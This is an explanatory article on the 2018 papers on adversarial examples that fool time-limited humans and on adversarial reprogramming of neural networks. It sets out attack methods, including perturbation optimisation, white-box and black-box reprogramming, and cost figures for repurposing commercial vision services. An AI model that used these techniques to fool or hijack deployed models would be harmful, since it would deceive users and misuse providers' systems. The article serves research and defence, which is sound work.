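# Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's coauthored work on adversarial examples and adversarial reprogramming

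## Adversarial examples and the two papers of 2018

In 2018 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Google Brain, was the last author of two papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reported that image changes designed to fool image classifiers also influence people who see the image for a fraction of a second. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that adding one fixed pattern to every input can make a classifier do a task it wasn't trained for, such as counting squares.

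Gamaleldin Elsayed was first author of both papers and did the work as a member of the Google AI Residency, a research training programme. Elsayed had completed a PhD at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in 2017. Sohl-Dickstein also came from neuroscience. According to his biography on the site of ICLR, a machine learning conference, he received his PhD in 2012 from Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience and is best known for inventing diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Ian Goodfellow, then also at Google Brain, coauthored both papers. The paper on human vision, published at the NeurIPS conference, has four more authors: Shreya Shankar, Brian Cheung, Nicolas Papernot and Alexey Kurakin.

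In machine learning, a paper's first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last is usually a senior researcher who guided it. Consistent with that custom, Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* described the research on human perception as a collaboration led by Elsayed and pointed readers to the follow-up study from the same year.

### Definitions

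The term "adversarial example" dates from 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixel values that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every picture they tried. In one set of examples, the network AlexNet labels each altered photograph an ostrich, although a person can hardly tell it from the original. Goodfellow (2018) acknowledged in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that a group around Battista Biggio had published a similar attack earlier in 2013.

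The perturbation is the change added to an image. Researchers usually limit it with a number, ε (epsilon), the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2 allows each red, green and blue value to rise or fall by at most 2. This limit prevents the attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels to erase or draw part of an object.

A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Goodfellow pointed out that the difference matters to someone trying to get past a face recognition system at a secure building, because the system has to mistake them for a person with access, not just for another stranger.

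In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's internal parameters and use them to calculate which way to change each pixel, while in a black-box attack the attacker has no access to the parameters. Goodfellow complained that authors use "black box" inconsistently, since some let the attacker send queries to the model and others do not. Many black-box attacks rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example built on one model to work on another that the attacker never examined. When Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on handwritten digits, examples built on one small network fooled a second network of a different size 20.3% of the time, while random noise of a larger average size never fooled it.

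An attacker can raise that rate by designing each example to fool several models at once. In an experiment by Liu and others that Goodfellow reproduced, images designed to fool four ImageNet classifiers (networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories) reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which was not used to design them, to between 0% and 6%. Elsayed's team later used the same method on people.

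Both 2018 papers take their definition of an adversarial example from *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI blog post by Goodfellow, Papernot and four others. Under that definition, an input is adversarial if an attacker intends it to cause a mistake, regardless of how it looks. In the human-vision paper, Elsayed and colleagues drew two consequences from this definition, and their experiment would have made no sense without them.

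The mistake an adversarial example causes is a departure from the correct answer, not from what a person would answer. Otherwise, nobody could build an adversarial example for people. The paper's example is the question of whether a number is prime, which a model should answer correctly rather than match a hurried person's guess. An adversarial example also doesn't have to be invisible. A perturbation that changes what someone takes an object to be has changed what they perceive, so requiring invisibility would also rule out adversarial examples for people by definition.

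The correct answer is harder to define for photographs than for prime numbers, because an altered photograph no longer records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues adopted the convention of keeping the label that people had given the unaltered photograph, and assumed that the perturbation was too small to turn the object into something else. Their experiment relies heavily on that assumption, because ε was 32 in the main test and the perturbation was plainly visible.

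Goodfellow said researchers limit perturbations to a size ε so that they can label the altered images correctly, and he called it a common misconception that the aim is to keep people from noticing the change. Paying people to look at every altered image is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the original image's label. This is safe only if the change cannot have altered the object, so ε should be as large as that condition allows. Goodfellow described contests over perturbations of limited size as a "toy game", valuable for basic research and irrelevant to most practical security. His own example of an adversarial input involved no perturbation. He photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model tagged the photo only as "material".

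### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the effect to simple arithmetic. It starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and classifies according to whether the total, called the score, is high or low.

Take an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. It has n = 150,528 inputs. Suppose that every weight has a size of m = 0.001, some of them positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights raises each input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each input that has a negative weight by ε. All the small changes then push the score the same way. For ε = 1 the score moves by

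ε × m × n = 1 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 150.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down by 1. Pushes in one direction mostly cancel pushes in the other, and the typical size of what is left grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

ε × m × √n ≈ 1 × 0.001 × 388 ≈ 0.4.

In both cases, no pixel value changes by more than one step in 255, but the attacker's perturbation shifts the score 388 times as far as the random one. The gap grows with image size, because doubling the width and height quadruples the attacker's shift, to about 600, but only doubles the random shift, to about 0.8.

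Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the prediction on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed every pixel's value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that hurt the classifier most. People can still read digits altered that much.

An attacker with white-box access to a deep network can calculate how sensitive its error is to a small change in each input, then treat these sensitivities, together called the gradient, as if they were the weights of a weighted sum. The fast gradient sign method moves each input by ε in the direction that raises the error. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a network misread 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The same reasoning offers an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models: models that learn the same task tend to arrive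 at similar weights, so a change that raises one model's error also raises the error of others. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still lists the alignment of perturbations with model weights as a factor in transfer.

The linear explanation is at best an incomplete account of real networks. It assumes that a network behaves like a weighted sum everywhere near an image, including at the adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test that this assumption failed. The original and adversarial images lay in different linear regions, and the network crossed between regions more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The arithmetic shows that many tiny changes can add up to a large one and that random noise is less effective than a designed perturbation, but it leaves open why deep networks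 in particular are so easy to fool.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Random noise is not an adequate substitute. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise added, fast-gradient examples still fooled it 86% to 90% of the time. Adversarial training reduced the rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2017) extended the method from small problems to ImageNet.

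Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form. Write θ for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for a perturbation within the permitted limit and L for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. The aim is to find

min over θ of the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

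In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most damage to a particular input. In the outer part, the defender chooses parameters that keep the average damage low under these attacks. In practice, training alternates between an algorithm that takes repeated small steps towards the worst perturbation it can find and a procedure that adjusts the model using the perturbed input. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks and 64% under transferred attacks.

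Early successes in defending models had to be interpreted carefully because, as OpenAI warned in its post, adversarial training may only hide the model's gradient. An attacker could then no longer use the gradient to work out how to change an input, but the model would still have the same weaknesses. The attacker can get around this by training a substitute model to imitate the defended one, building adversarial examples against the substitute, and relying on them to transfer to the defended model.

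Nine years later, the defence partly works. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four of the better robust ImageNet classifiers on a random sample of 1,000 photographs, attacked with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four methods.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack, ε = 4/255 |
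|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

This ε is on a scale from 0 to 1, as is common in robustness tests. It equals 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, an eighth of what Elsayed's team used in their main test on people. Even at that size, the best of the four gets more than a third of the attacked photographs wrong. The accuracies under attack are upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them.

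Robust classifiers are also less accurate on ordinary photographs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with the published accuracy of the same architectures after normal training, and found the robust ones 8.5 percentage points worse on average. The newest model in his source, the public ranking RobustBench, dates from 2024. Whether robustness is worth this loss of accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Goodfellow calculated that, for one defended ImageNet model from 2018, about 7.1% of inputs would have to be adversarial before the defended version made fewer errors overall than the undefended one.

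### Two assumptions of the time

Nearly all of this work assumed that an attacker wants wrong answers. In the reprogramming paper, Elsayed and colleagues observed that most earlier attacks either degraded a model's performance or forced an output the attacker had chosen in advance. Even an adversarial patch, a printed design that works on many images, only makes a classifier give one fixed label, such as "toaster". But an attacker might want correct answers to a different question, for instance to make somebody else's photo service solve the puzzles that keep out spam accounts. This attacker doesn't know the right output for each input beforehand and uses the attack to get it. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its original answers under small perturbations, was not designed to prevent this kind of attack.

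Researchers also assumed that people are immune to adversarial examples. People fall for optical illusions, but illusions do not generally look like small perturbations of ordinary photographs, and nobody makes them by optimising against a neural network. A white-box attack on the brain is impossible because no one can read out its parameters. Elsayed and colleagues wrote that, according to the current understanding, transferable adversarial examples have no effect on human vision, but that nobody had tested this thoroughly.

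Some earlier results hinted that adversarial examples might also affect people. When researchers made perturbations strong enough to work across different viewpoints or models, the altered images sometimes began to look like the target class to people too. For example, a cat altered so that classifiers would label it a computer took on features that seemed computer-like. Elsayed and colleagues argued that finding out whether people are affected would be useful either way. If people resist these attacks, a visual system that resists them is possible, and engineers can look for the mechanism. If people do not, security research should perhaps focus less on making models robust and more on building systems that stay secure even when they contain fallible models. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) later wrote in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that adversarial examples show how closely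 an outsider can control an artificial neural network, and that he had wanted to know whether a human brain could be controlled as closely.

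## Making a classifier do a different task

Adversarial reprogramming makes a network perform a new task without changing any of its parameters. The attacker controls only the input and the interpretation of the output. Elsayed and colleagues used this method to make six ImageNet classifiers count squares, recognise handwritten digits and classify small photographs.

### The method

An input function converts each example of the new task into an image of the size the network accepts. For this image, the frozen network assigns a probability to each of its 1,000 categories. A label mapping, which the attacker fixes in advance, matches some of those categories with answers to the new task.

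In the 2018 experiments, the input function put a small picture in the middle of a large image and filled the rest with a coloured pattern, the adversarial program, which is the same for every picture. Elsayed and colleagues wrote the program as

P = tanh(W ⊙ M).

W is a grid of adjustable numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. M is a mask of the same size, with 0 where the small picture goes and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, which these networks use for pixel values. The network receives X + P, where X is the small picture surrounded by zeros. The mask isn't essential, and the team used it only to make the images easier to interpret.

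To find W, the attacker needs example pictures with known answers and, in this version of the attack, white-box access. The quantity to minimise is

−log p + λ‖W‖²,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the ImageNet categories standing for the correct answer. The first term shrinks as p approaches 1. The second, weighted by a constant λ, penalises large values in W, so that the program doesn't fit accidental features of the examples. An optimiser calculates how each entry of W affects the total, adjusts all the entries slightly and repeats. Networks learn in the same way, except that here the adjustable numbers are in the image.

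For the counting task, each picture measured 36 × 36 pixels and contained between one and ten white squares, placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. The full image measured 299 × 299. That leaves

299² − 36² = 89,401 − 1,296 = 88,105 pixels

for the program, or 264,315 numbers to learn, since each pixel has three colour values. The label mapping used the first ten ImageNet categories in order, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. Once the program is ready, the attacker's own work is small: put the frame around a new picture, send it to the network, and read "ostrich" as "ten squares".

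### Why a linear model can't be reprogrammed

The weighted sum that makes a linear classifier so easy to fool also protects it from reprogramming. Let x be the small picture and θ the program. A linear model gives each category the score

v·x + u·θ,

where v and u are fixed weights. The second term is the same number for every picture. With it, an attacker can raise the score of "ostrich" until the model always answers "ostrich", but the weights v treat the picture exactly as before. A new task requires the program to change how the picture affects the output, so the model needs some operation in which x and θ interact.

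Deep networks have many such operations. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x + θ), where x now stands for a single signal from the picture and θ for the offset that the program adds to it. A fixed offset can switch the unit on or off. For x between −1 and 1, setting θ = 1 makes the unit output x + 1, which preserves every difference in x, while setting θ = −1 makes it output 0 whatever x is.

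Two units are enough to produce different functions from the same frozen weights. Take a network that computes

max(0, x + θ₁) + max(0, −x + θ₂).

With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, the output is x + 1, which rises with x. Swapping the two offsets gives 1 − x, which falls as x rises. Setting both to 0 gives the absolute value of x. Without the ReLUs, the two x terms would cancel and the output would be θ₁ + θ₂ for every picture.

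An attacker can't normally choose each offset separately, because the program affects the units only through the network's fixed weights. Experiments are needed to determine how much control remains in a real network.

### Results on trained networks

The table gives the accuracy of each reprogrammed network. For the digits (from the MNIST collection) and the photographs, the team measured accuracy on pictures they had not used to find the program. Guessing would score about 10% on each task.

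| Network | Counting squares | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% |

The counting scores are the highest but the least informative. There are only 58,650 different ways to place one to ten squares in sixteen positions, and the team tested each program on 100,000 pictures, so a high score could come from memorising rather than counting. The digit scores are better evidence because Inception V3 did nearly as well on new digits (97.53%) as on those used to find the program (97.81%), which rules out simple memorising.

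On CIFAR-10 the programs did about as well as a plain fully connected network trained for the task. Elsayed and colleagues couldn't tell whether input patterns are too limited for this task or whether their optimiser had failed to find a good one.

The new task doesn't need to look anything like the old one. Digits resemble photographs in some respects, since both contain edges and strokes, which an ImageNet classifier has already learned to detect. To test whether this resemblance explained the success with digits, the team scrambled the digits' pixels, which destroys every edge and stroke. The reprogrammed networks still reached about 97% accuracy.

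Adversarial training gave almost no protection against reprogramming. An adversarially trained Inception V3 network scored 97.52% on the digits once reprogrammed, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary version. This was one network on one fairly easy task, but the result is not surprising. Adversarial training guards against small perturbations, whereas the program for the digits filled more than 99% of the image and could use the full range of pixel values. The team also made programs that were small, faint or hidden in an ordinary photograph, with some loss of accuracy.

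### The dispute over untrained networks

Elsayed and colleagues also tried to reprogram untrained versions of the six architectures, with random weights. ResNet V2 50 reached 93% accuracy on handwritten digits, but the other five reached only 10% to 45%. The team concluded that a network's original task matters for reprogramming. This surprised them because earlier theory suggested that random networks have a rich structure that a program could exploit. They suspected that the random weights might simply have the wrong scale.

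*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) supports that suspicion. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale signals using a mean and a variance recorded during training. In an untrained network, standard software sets the mean to 0 and the variance to 1, so these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić sent a single batch of 50 random-noise images through each untrained network, let the layers record the mean and variance of their inputs, and then froze the network. Programs for handwritten digits now reached 88.8% to 91.8% accuracy on five architectures and 72.0% on the sixth, ResNet-152V2.

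In these runs they had also changed how the program and the picture combine. They enlarged each digit to fill the whole image and blended it with the program, weighting the digit at about 4.6% and the program at 95.4%. This worked better and more reliably than a frame, so batch normalisation may not account for the whole improvement over 2018.

Their paper also proves that reprogramming can work on random two-layer ReLU networks. The new task has two classes, represented by opposite corners of a high-dimensional cube, and every example is a noisy copy of one corner. Some units happen to push the output the right way, and others push it the wrong way. The program gives the helpful units an offset of 0 and the unhelpful ones a large negative offset, which reduces their contribution. If the network has no more units than inputs, the program has enough adjustable numbers to set every offset separately.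 Under mild conditions on the difficulty of the task, the expected accuracy then approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows.

Training can prevent reprogramming. In the same two-layer setting, Englert and Lazić proved that if training on two easily separated classes continues indefinitely, every active unit ends up pointing in one of two directions, so the attacker has almost no variety of units to choose from. If the attacker has fixed the label mapping beforehand, then for half of the possible directions of the new task, accuracy falls towards 50% whatever the program. Englert and Lazić did not test this prediction on realistic networks, and the ImageNet classifiers of 2018 were reprogrammable after training. Still, the two proofs are evidence against the view that training is what makes a network reprogrammable.

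Predicting success for a particular network and task is harder. Zheng and others proposed that a program should work best when the gradients for different inputs point the same way, because one program has to serve every input. Englert and Lazić objected that, in Zheng's experiments, this agreement correlated significantly with accuracy only when measured after reprogramming, which is too late for a prediction.

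### Could an attacker steal computation?

Elsayed and colleagues described theft of computing power as the most direct danger. They considered it worse if an attacker used a service for something that its provider forbids on ethical grounds. They speculated that the danger could be greater with recurrent networks, which process sequences and can in principle carry out any computation. An attacker might need only inputs that trigger a few simple operations, such as raising or lowering a counter, and could then combine those operations into arbitrary programs.

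Their own demonstration was far from a practical way to steal computing power. It required the network's parameters, and someone who has those can usually run the network themselves. The tasks could also be solved with little computation by other means. Adding up the brightness of the pixels is enough to count identical squares, and much smaller networks can recognise handwritten digits. Finding a program took far more computation. For Inception V3 and the digits, the team ran 60,000 training steps of 400 images each, or 24 million passes through a full-size ImageNet classifier.

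Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, removed the need for parameters. Their black-box method estimates the gradient from the model's answers alone. It makes small random changes to the program, observes how each one affects the loss, and combines the results:

gradient ≈ (d/q) × Σ [(L(P + μuᵢ) − L(P)) / μ] × uᵢ

Here L is the loss, d is the number of values in the program P, u₁ to u_q are random directions, and μ is a small step size. Each estimate is approximate and takes q + 1 queries per example, but Tsai and colleagues reported results comparable to white-box reprogramming for classifying autism spectrum disorder and detecting melanoma and diabetic eye disease.

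The method also worked on commercial services. *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022), an overview by one of the method's inventors, reports that about $20 was enough to reprogram three models for medical classification. Two were content-moderation services from Clarifai, and the third was a traffic-sign classifier built with Microsoft's Custom Vision service. An outsider could therefore use a commercial model for a purpose its provider had not planned, although this was not theft, because the researchers paid for their queries.

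The economics look much worse for a thief in a more recent test. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt paid services to EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images sorted by land use, with 16 training images per category. They compared their own method with Tsai's and with BlackVIP, a later black-box method. The costs include training as well as classifying the test images.

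| Method | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: cost | Clarifai: accuracy | Clarifai: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reprogramming | 59.4% | $14.60 | not possible | – |
| Tsai and colleagues | 59.1% | $72.20 | 68.1% | $48.10 |
| BlackVIP | 60.1% | $101.00 | 72.1% | $67.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 87.2% | $0.30 | 83.2% | $0.20 |

Black-box reprogramming barely worked on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such models are less sensitive to small random changes in an image, so their answers provide little information about how to improve the program. Their own method sends each of the 160 training images to the service once, trains a single layer on top of a local network to imitate the answers, and then reprograms the local network with exact gradients. This takes a little of the service's knowledge and does nearly all the computing locally, the opposite of what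 Elsayed's team had feared. Zhang and colleagues tested the older methods as competitors to their own and used only one dataset for the commercial services, but the difference in cost is more than a hundredfold.

### From attack to tool

Tsai and colleagues already presented reprogramming as a way to reuse a good model where data are scarce. Chen calls this use model reprogramming and traces it to the 2018 paper, but describes that paper's accuracy as "mediocre". The method is attractive because it can require training only as many values as the input contains, however large the frozen model is. Researchers have reprogrammed a speech model to classify time series such as heart recordings, and it beat or tied the best alternative on 19 of 30 datasets. Researchers have also reprogrammed English language models to predict whether molecules are toxic. By 2025 the name had largely lost its hostile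 meaning. In *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025) treat "adversarial reprogramming" as another term for a standard way of adapting image models.

There are limits on which tasks fit. According to Chen, the new task's inputs must be no larger than the old ones, and it must have no more categories. Chen also cites a theorem that bounds the error on the new task by

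error on the old task + 2√K × D,

where K is the number of original categories and D measures how far apart the network's internal representations of the old data and the reprogrammed new data are. This fits the result with scrambled digits, since the raw images can look entirely different as long as their representations end up close together. As a numerical guarantee the bound is weak. With K = 1,000, the factor 2√K is about 63, while the error as the theorem defines it can never exceed about 1.4. D would have to be below roughly 0.02 before the bound ruled anything out.

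*Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Chen coauthored, groups model reprogramming with two techniques from language models. Prompt tuning inserts trained numerical vectors into the model's internal layers. Prompt instruction, the everyday kind of prompting, puts written instructions or worked examples in the input and trains nothing. All three redirect a frozen model by changing the information it receives, and the survey classifies them by where the change enters, whether training produces it, and how the user interprets the output. The grouping is useful, but it obscures a difference that matters for security, which is that developers intend chatbots to take on new tasks when users ask, while nobody designed an ImageNet classifier to accept instructions.

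*Repromia* (Huang, Wang and Wang, 2026) again uses reprogramming for an attack, training input patterns that help reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) question how much the program contributes to accuracy. Their label mapping uses all 1,000 of the network's outputs, whereas most earlier mappings use only a few. From one pass through the training examples, they calculate the average output for each new class and how the outputs vary together, then derive a weighted sum that separates the classes. With a frozen ResNet-18 and no trained program, this mapping averaged 69.1% accuracy across 12 image tasks. The best earlier mapping that did not itself need gradient training averaged 50.7%, even with a program trained for 200 passes through the data.

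On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' method reached 86.9% accuracy, far above the 59% to 69% that Elsayed's team reported in 2018. The earlier results may have been lower partly because Elsayed's team ignored most of the network's output. The comparison isn't exact, because Li and colleagues enlarged the photographs to fill the network's input. Training a program still helped on tasks far from the network's original one. On photographs of house numbers, 20 passes of training raised accuracy from 60.6% to 84.7%.

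## The 2018 experiment on people who saw images briefly

The other 2018 paper describes an attack on the human visual system. Because nobody can read out a brain's parameters, Elsayed and colleagues designed perturbations to fool artificial networks and relied on them transferring to people. To make transfer more likely, they attacked ten networks at once and blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does. They also showed the images so briefly that people would make some mistakes even without the perturbations.

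### Building the perturbations

The ten networks were ImageNet classifiers with the six architectures that the team reprogrammed in the other paper. Few people can recognise a category such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", so the team merged some of the 1,000 categories into six familiar classes and paired them as cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. A network's probability for "dog" was the sum of its probabilities for the categories merged into that class.

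Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, an earlier version of the paper, explain how they made all ten networks take a cat for a dog. The attack minimises

J = −log P(dog),

where P(dog) is the geometric mean of the ten networks' probabilities, rescaled so that "dog" and "not dog" add up to 1. This kind of average gives a lot of weight to a network that strongly resists. If one network puts "dog" at 90% and another at 1%, their ordinary average is 45.5%, but the rescaled geometric mean is only 23%. The attack therefore gains more by winning over the second network than it would under an ordinary average.

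Each step moves every pixel value by 2 in the direction that lowers J, then pulls back any value more than ε from the original. With ε = 32, a value needs at least 16 steps to reach the limit. For the main test, the team kept only images that fooled all ten networks.

A network receives the whole image equally sharply, but people see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. A perturbation that depended on fine detail near the edge of the picture would fool a network but be invisible to a person looking at the centre. To correct for this, the team put a "retinal layer" in front of each network to blur the image more strongly further from the centre. They calculated the blur from the size of the picture, the viewer's distance from the screen and measurements of macaque vision. Gradients pass through this layer, so the attack tends to make changes that survive the blur.

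One purpose of the brief exposure was to make small effects measurable. People with enough time tell cats from dogs almost perfectly, so a slight bias towards the wrong answer would not show in their scores. When rushed, they make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, and a slight bias can change more of their answers.

A brief exposure should also make the brain work more like the networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. The visual cortex has many times more feedback than feedforward connections, and feedback takes time. Researchers often limit this time by showing a mask, a meaningless pattern, straight after the image. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* cites masking studies as evidence that non-feedforward connections help people recognise objects in complex scenes.

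### The four conditions

The 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen and looked at a cross in its centre. An image then replaced the cross for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten random black-and-white masks of 20 milliseconds each. Participants had to press one of two buttons to say which class they had seen, with no option for "neither". Each session used one pair of classes, and each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

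| Condition | What people saw | ε | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A photograph from one of the two classes | – | How often people err at this speed anyway |
| Adversarial | Such a photograph, perturbed towards the other class | 32 | Whether the perturbation adds errors |
| Flipped | The same, but with the perturbation turned upside down | 32 | Whether any perturbation of this size and texture adds as many errors |
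| False | A photograph of something else, perturbed towards one of the two classes | 40 | Whether the perturbation steers the choice or only makes the picture harder to see |

The flipped condition is needed because any visible disturbance makes a picture harder to recognise. The perturbation keeps its size and nearly all its statistical properties when turned upside down, but it no longer lines up with the object. If people made mistakes only because the images were noisy, both versions should cause equally many mistakes.

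The adversarial version might still happen to cover the parts people need to recognise the object, such as a cat's ears. The false condition addresses this. Someone might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". Both answers are wrong, and covering up parts of the aeroplane gives no reason to prefer one of them. Half of the images targeted each class, so if the perturbation had no influence, people would choose the targeted class 50% of the time.

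The team also removed photographs that people could classify by colour or brightness alone. They excluded pictures with large green lawns from the cat and dog group, for example, because nearly all of them showed dogs.

### Results

In the false condition, people chose the targeted class significantly more often than chance in all three groups. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables.

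When the correct answer was available, people were less accurate on average on adversarial images than on clean ones. The table compares adversarial with flipped perturbations and includes results for two networks that the team had not used to design the images. The p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of perturbation were equally harmful.

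| Classes | Participants less accurate with adversarial than flipped | p | ResNet V2 50 fooled | Adversarially trained Inception V3 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 22 of 35 | < 0.001 | 87% | 89% |
| Spider, snake | 16 of 24 | 0.05 | 85% | 87% |
| Broccoli, cabbage | 23 of 32 | < 0.001 | 57% | 74% |

Flipped perturbations fooled these two networks at most 1.5% of the time, which supports their use as a control. The high success rates of the adversarial versions are less surprising given that the ten attacked networks included other instances of both Inception V3 and ResNet V2 50. The two test networks were therefore much more similar to the attacked networks than people are.

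The effect on people was far smaller. Their error rate was on average 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the flipped condition, according to the team's follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023).

The team examined the altered images for clues to how the perturbations worked, but did not test any of its explanations. The perturbations seemed to break up some edges, sharpen others, change textures and make use of dark areas, where a small change in pixel values is easier to see.

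### How strong is the evidence?

The counts of participants are weaker evidence than the smallest p-values. A fair coin tossed 35 times comes up heads at least 22 times about 9% of the time. The chance is about 8% for at least 16 heads in 24 tosses, and about 1% for at least 23 in 32. The team calculated the p-values from averages over all trials, and each person contributed many of those trials. But the 2023 analysis, which appears to use one error rate per person and pair of classes, still found a difference across the three groups with p below 0.001. An overall effect is therefore well supported, but the evidence for each pair separately is weaker.

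Elsayed and colleagues reported a correlation of −1 between the perceptual bias in the false condition and response time, but this statistic deserves little weight. It means that people answered fastest in the group where the perturbations worked best, which the team took as a sign of greater confidence. The calculation used only three points, one average per group, and even unrelated quantities would put three groups in opposite orders one time in six. People may also react faster to snakes than to cabbages regardless of the perturbations. The team replied in part by reporting the same inverse relationship within groups. When the correct answer was available, however, people took longer over adversarial images, although only two of these comparisons were statistically significant. The team suggested that features of the true and the targeted class were competing.

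The evidence that people with unlimited time are not fooled is also thin. In slides from September 2018 about *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues give figures for one altered image of a spider. Four of the six people who saw it briefly called it a snake, compared with none of the 13 who could look for as long as they liked. Those 13 answered an email survey after the experiment, so their screens, viewing distance and viewing time were not controlled. In the published paper, the researchers call this just a "survey" and invite readers to check other examples themselves. In a later untimed test with images of cats and dogs, Veerabadran and colleagues still found somewhat more errors on adversarial images, 13.5% against 8.9%.

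NeurIPS published three reviews of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues. The first reviewer supported publication but asked whether people might have pressed the wrong button, since the class assigned to each button changed between sessions. The published version mentions both labels beside the buttons and practice trials with feedback, which are absent from the earlier version's description of the set-up. The second reviewer praised the design but had little expertise in experiments on perception.

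The third reviewer was more sceptical, and suspected that the results might only show that cats and dogs look alike at a glance. This resemblance does not explain the accuracy results, because the flipped condition used the same classes and produced fewer errors. In the false condition, the images were divided equally between the two targets, which should cancel out any effect of resemblance.

That second reply still has a weakness. For the false condition, the team kept only images that fooled at least seven of the ten networks. A photograph of a wolf probably passes this filter more easily when the target is "dog" than when it is "cat", and people would lean towards "dog" even without the perturbation. Showing people the same photographs unperturbed would have resolved this, but that was not one of the four conditions.

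### The time limit and the change of title

The third reviewer also objected that people normally see without a time limit, and that this makes the findings less useful in practice. The paper doesn't dispute this. It uses the time limit to detect a small influence, and its conclusion covers only "time-limited humans".

The original title, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, claimed more than the later one. That version's abstract already mentioned time-limited observers, but it also claimed the first adversarial examples designed to fool humans. The opening figure showed a picture of a cat that the team had altered to look like a dog, and the effect was strong even for people who looked at it for a long time. In the discussion, the team asked whether the picture was objectively a dog, or a cat that fools people into seeing a dog.

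The third arXiv version, from 22 May 2018, has the new title. The conference reviewers had already referred to "time-limited" humans, so the change was probably not a response to their criticism. The published paper no longer opens with the cat and instead includes a new argument that the perturbations left the true class unchanged because people without a time limit generally still recognised it.

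The narrower claim about brief viewing is easier to defend because the team had no independent way to determine the correct answer for an image that fools even unhurried people. They wrote that future attempts to fool such people would need a better standard than human labelling.

### Does the brain have a defence worth copying?

The team had reasoned that a brain that resists adversarial examples would show that such resistance is possible, just as human sight had shown that object recognition was possible before any machine could do it. The result didn't settle whether engineers should copy the brain or plan for fallible models, because the perturbations influenced people who had little time to look at the images but apparently not most people who had more time.

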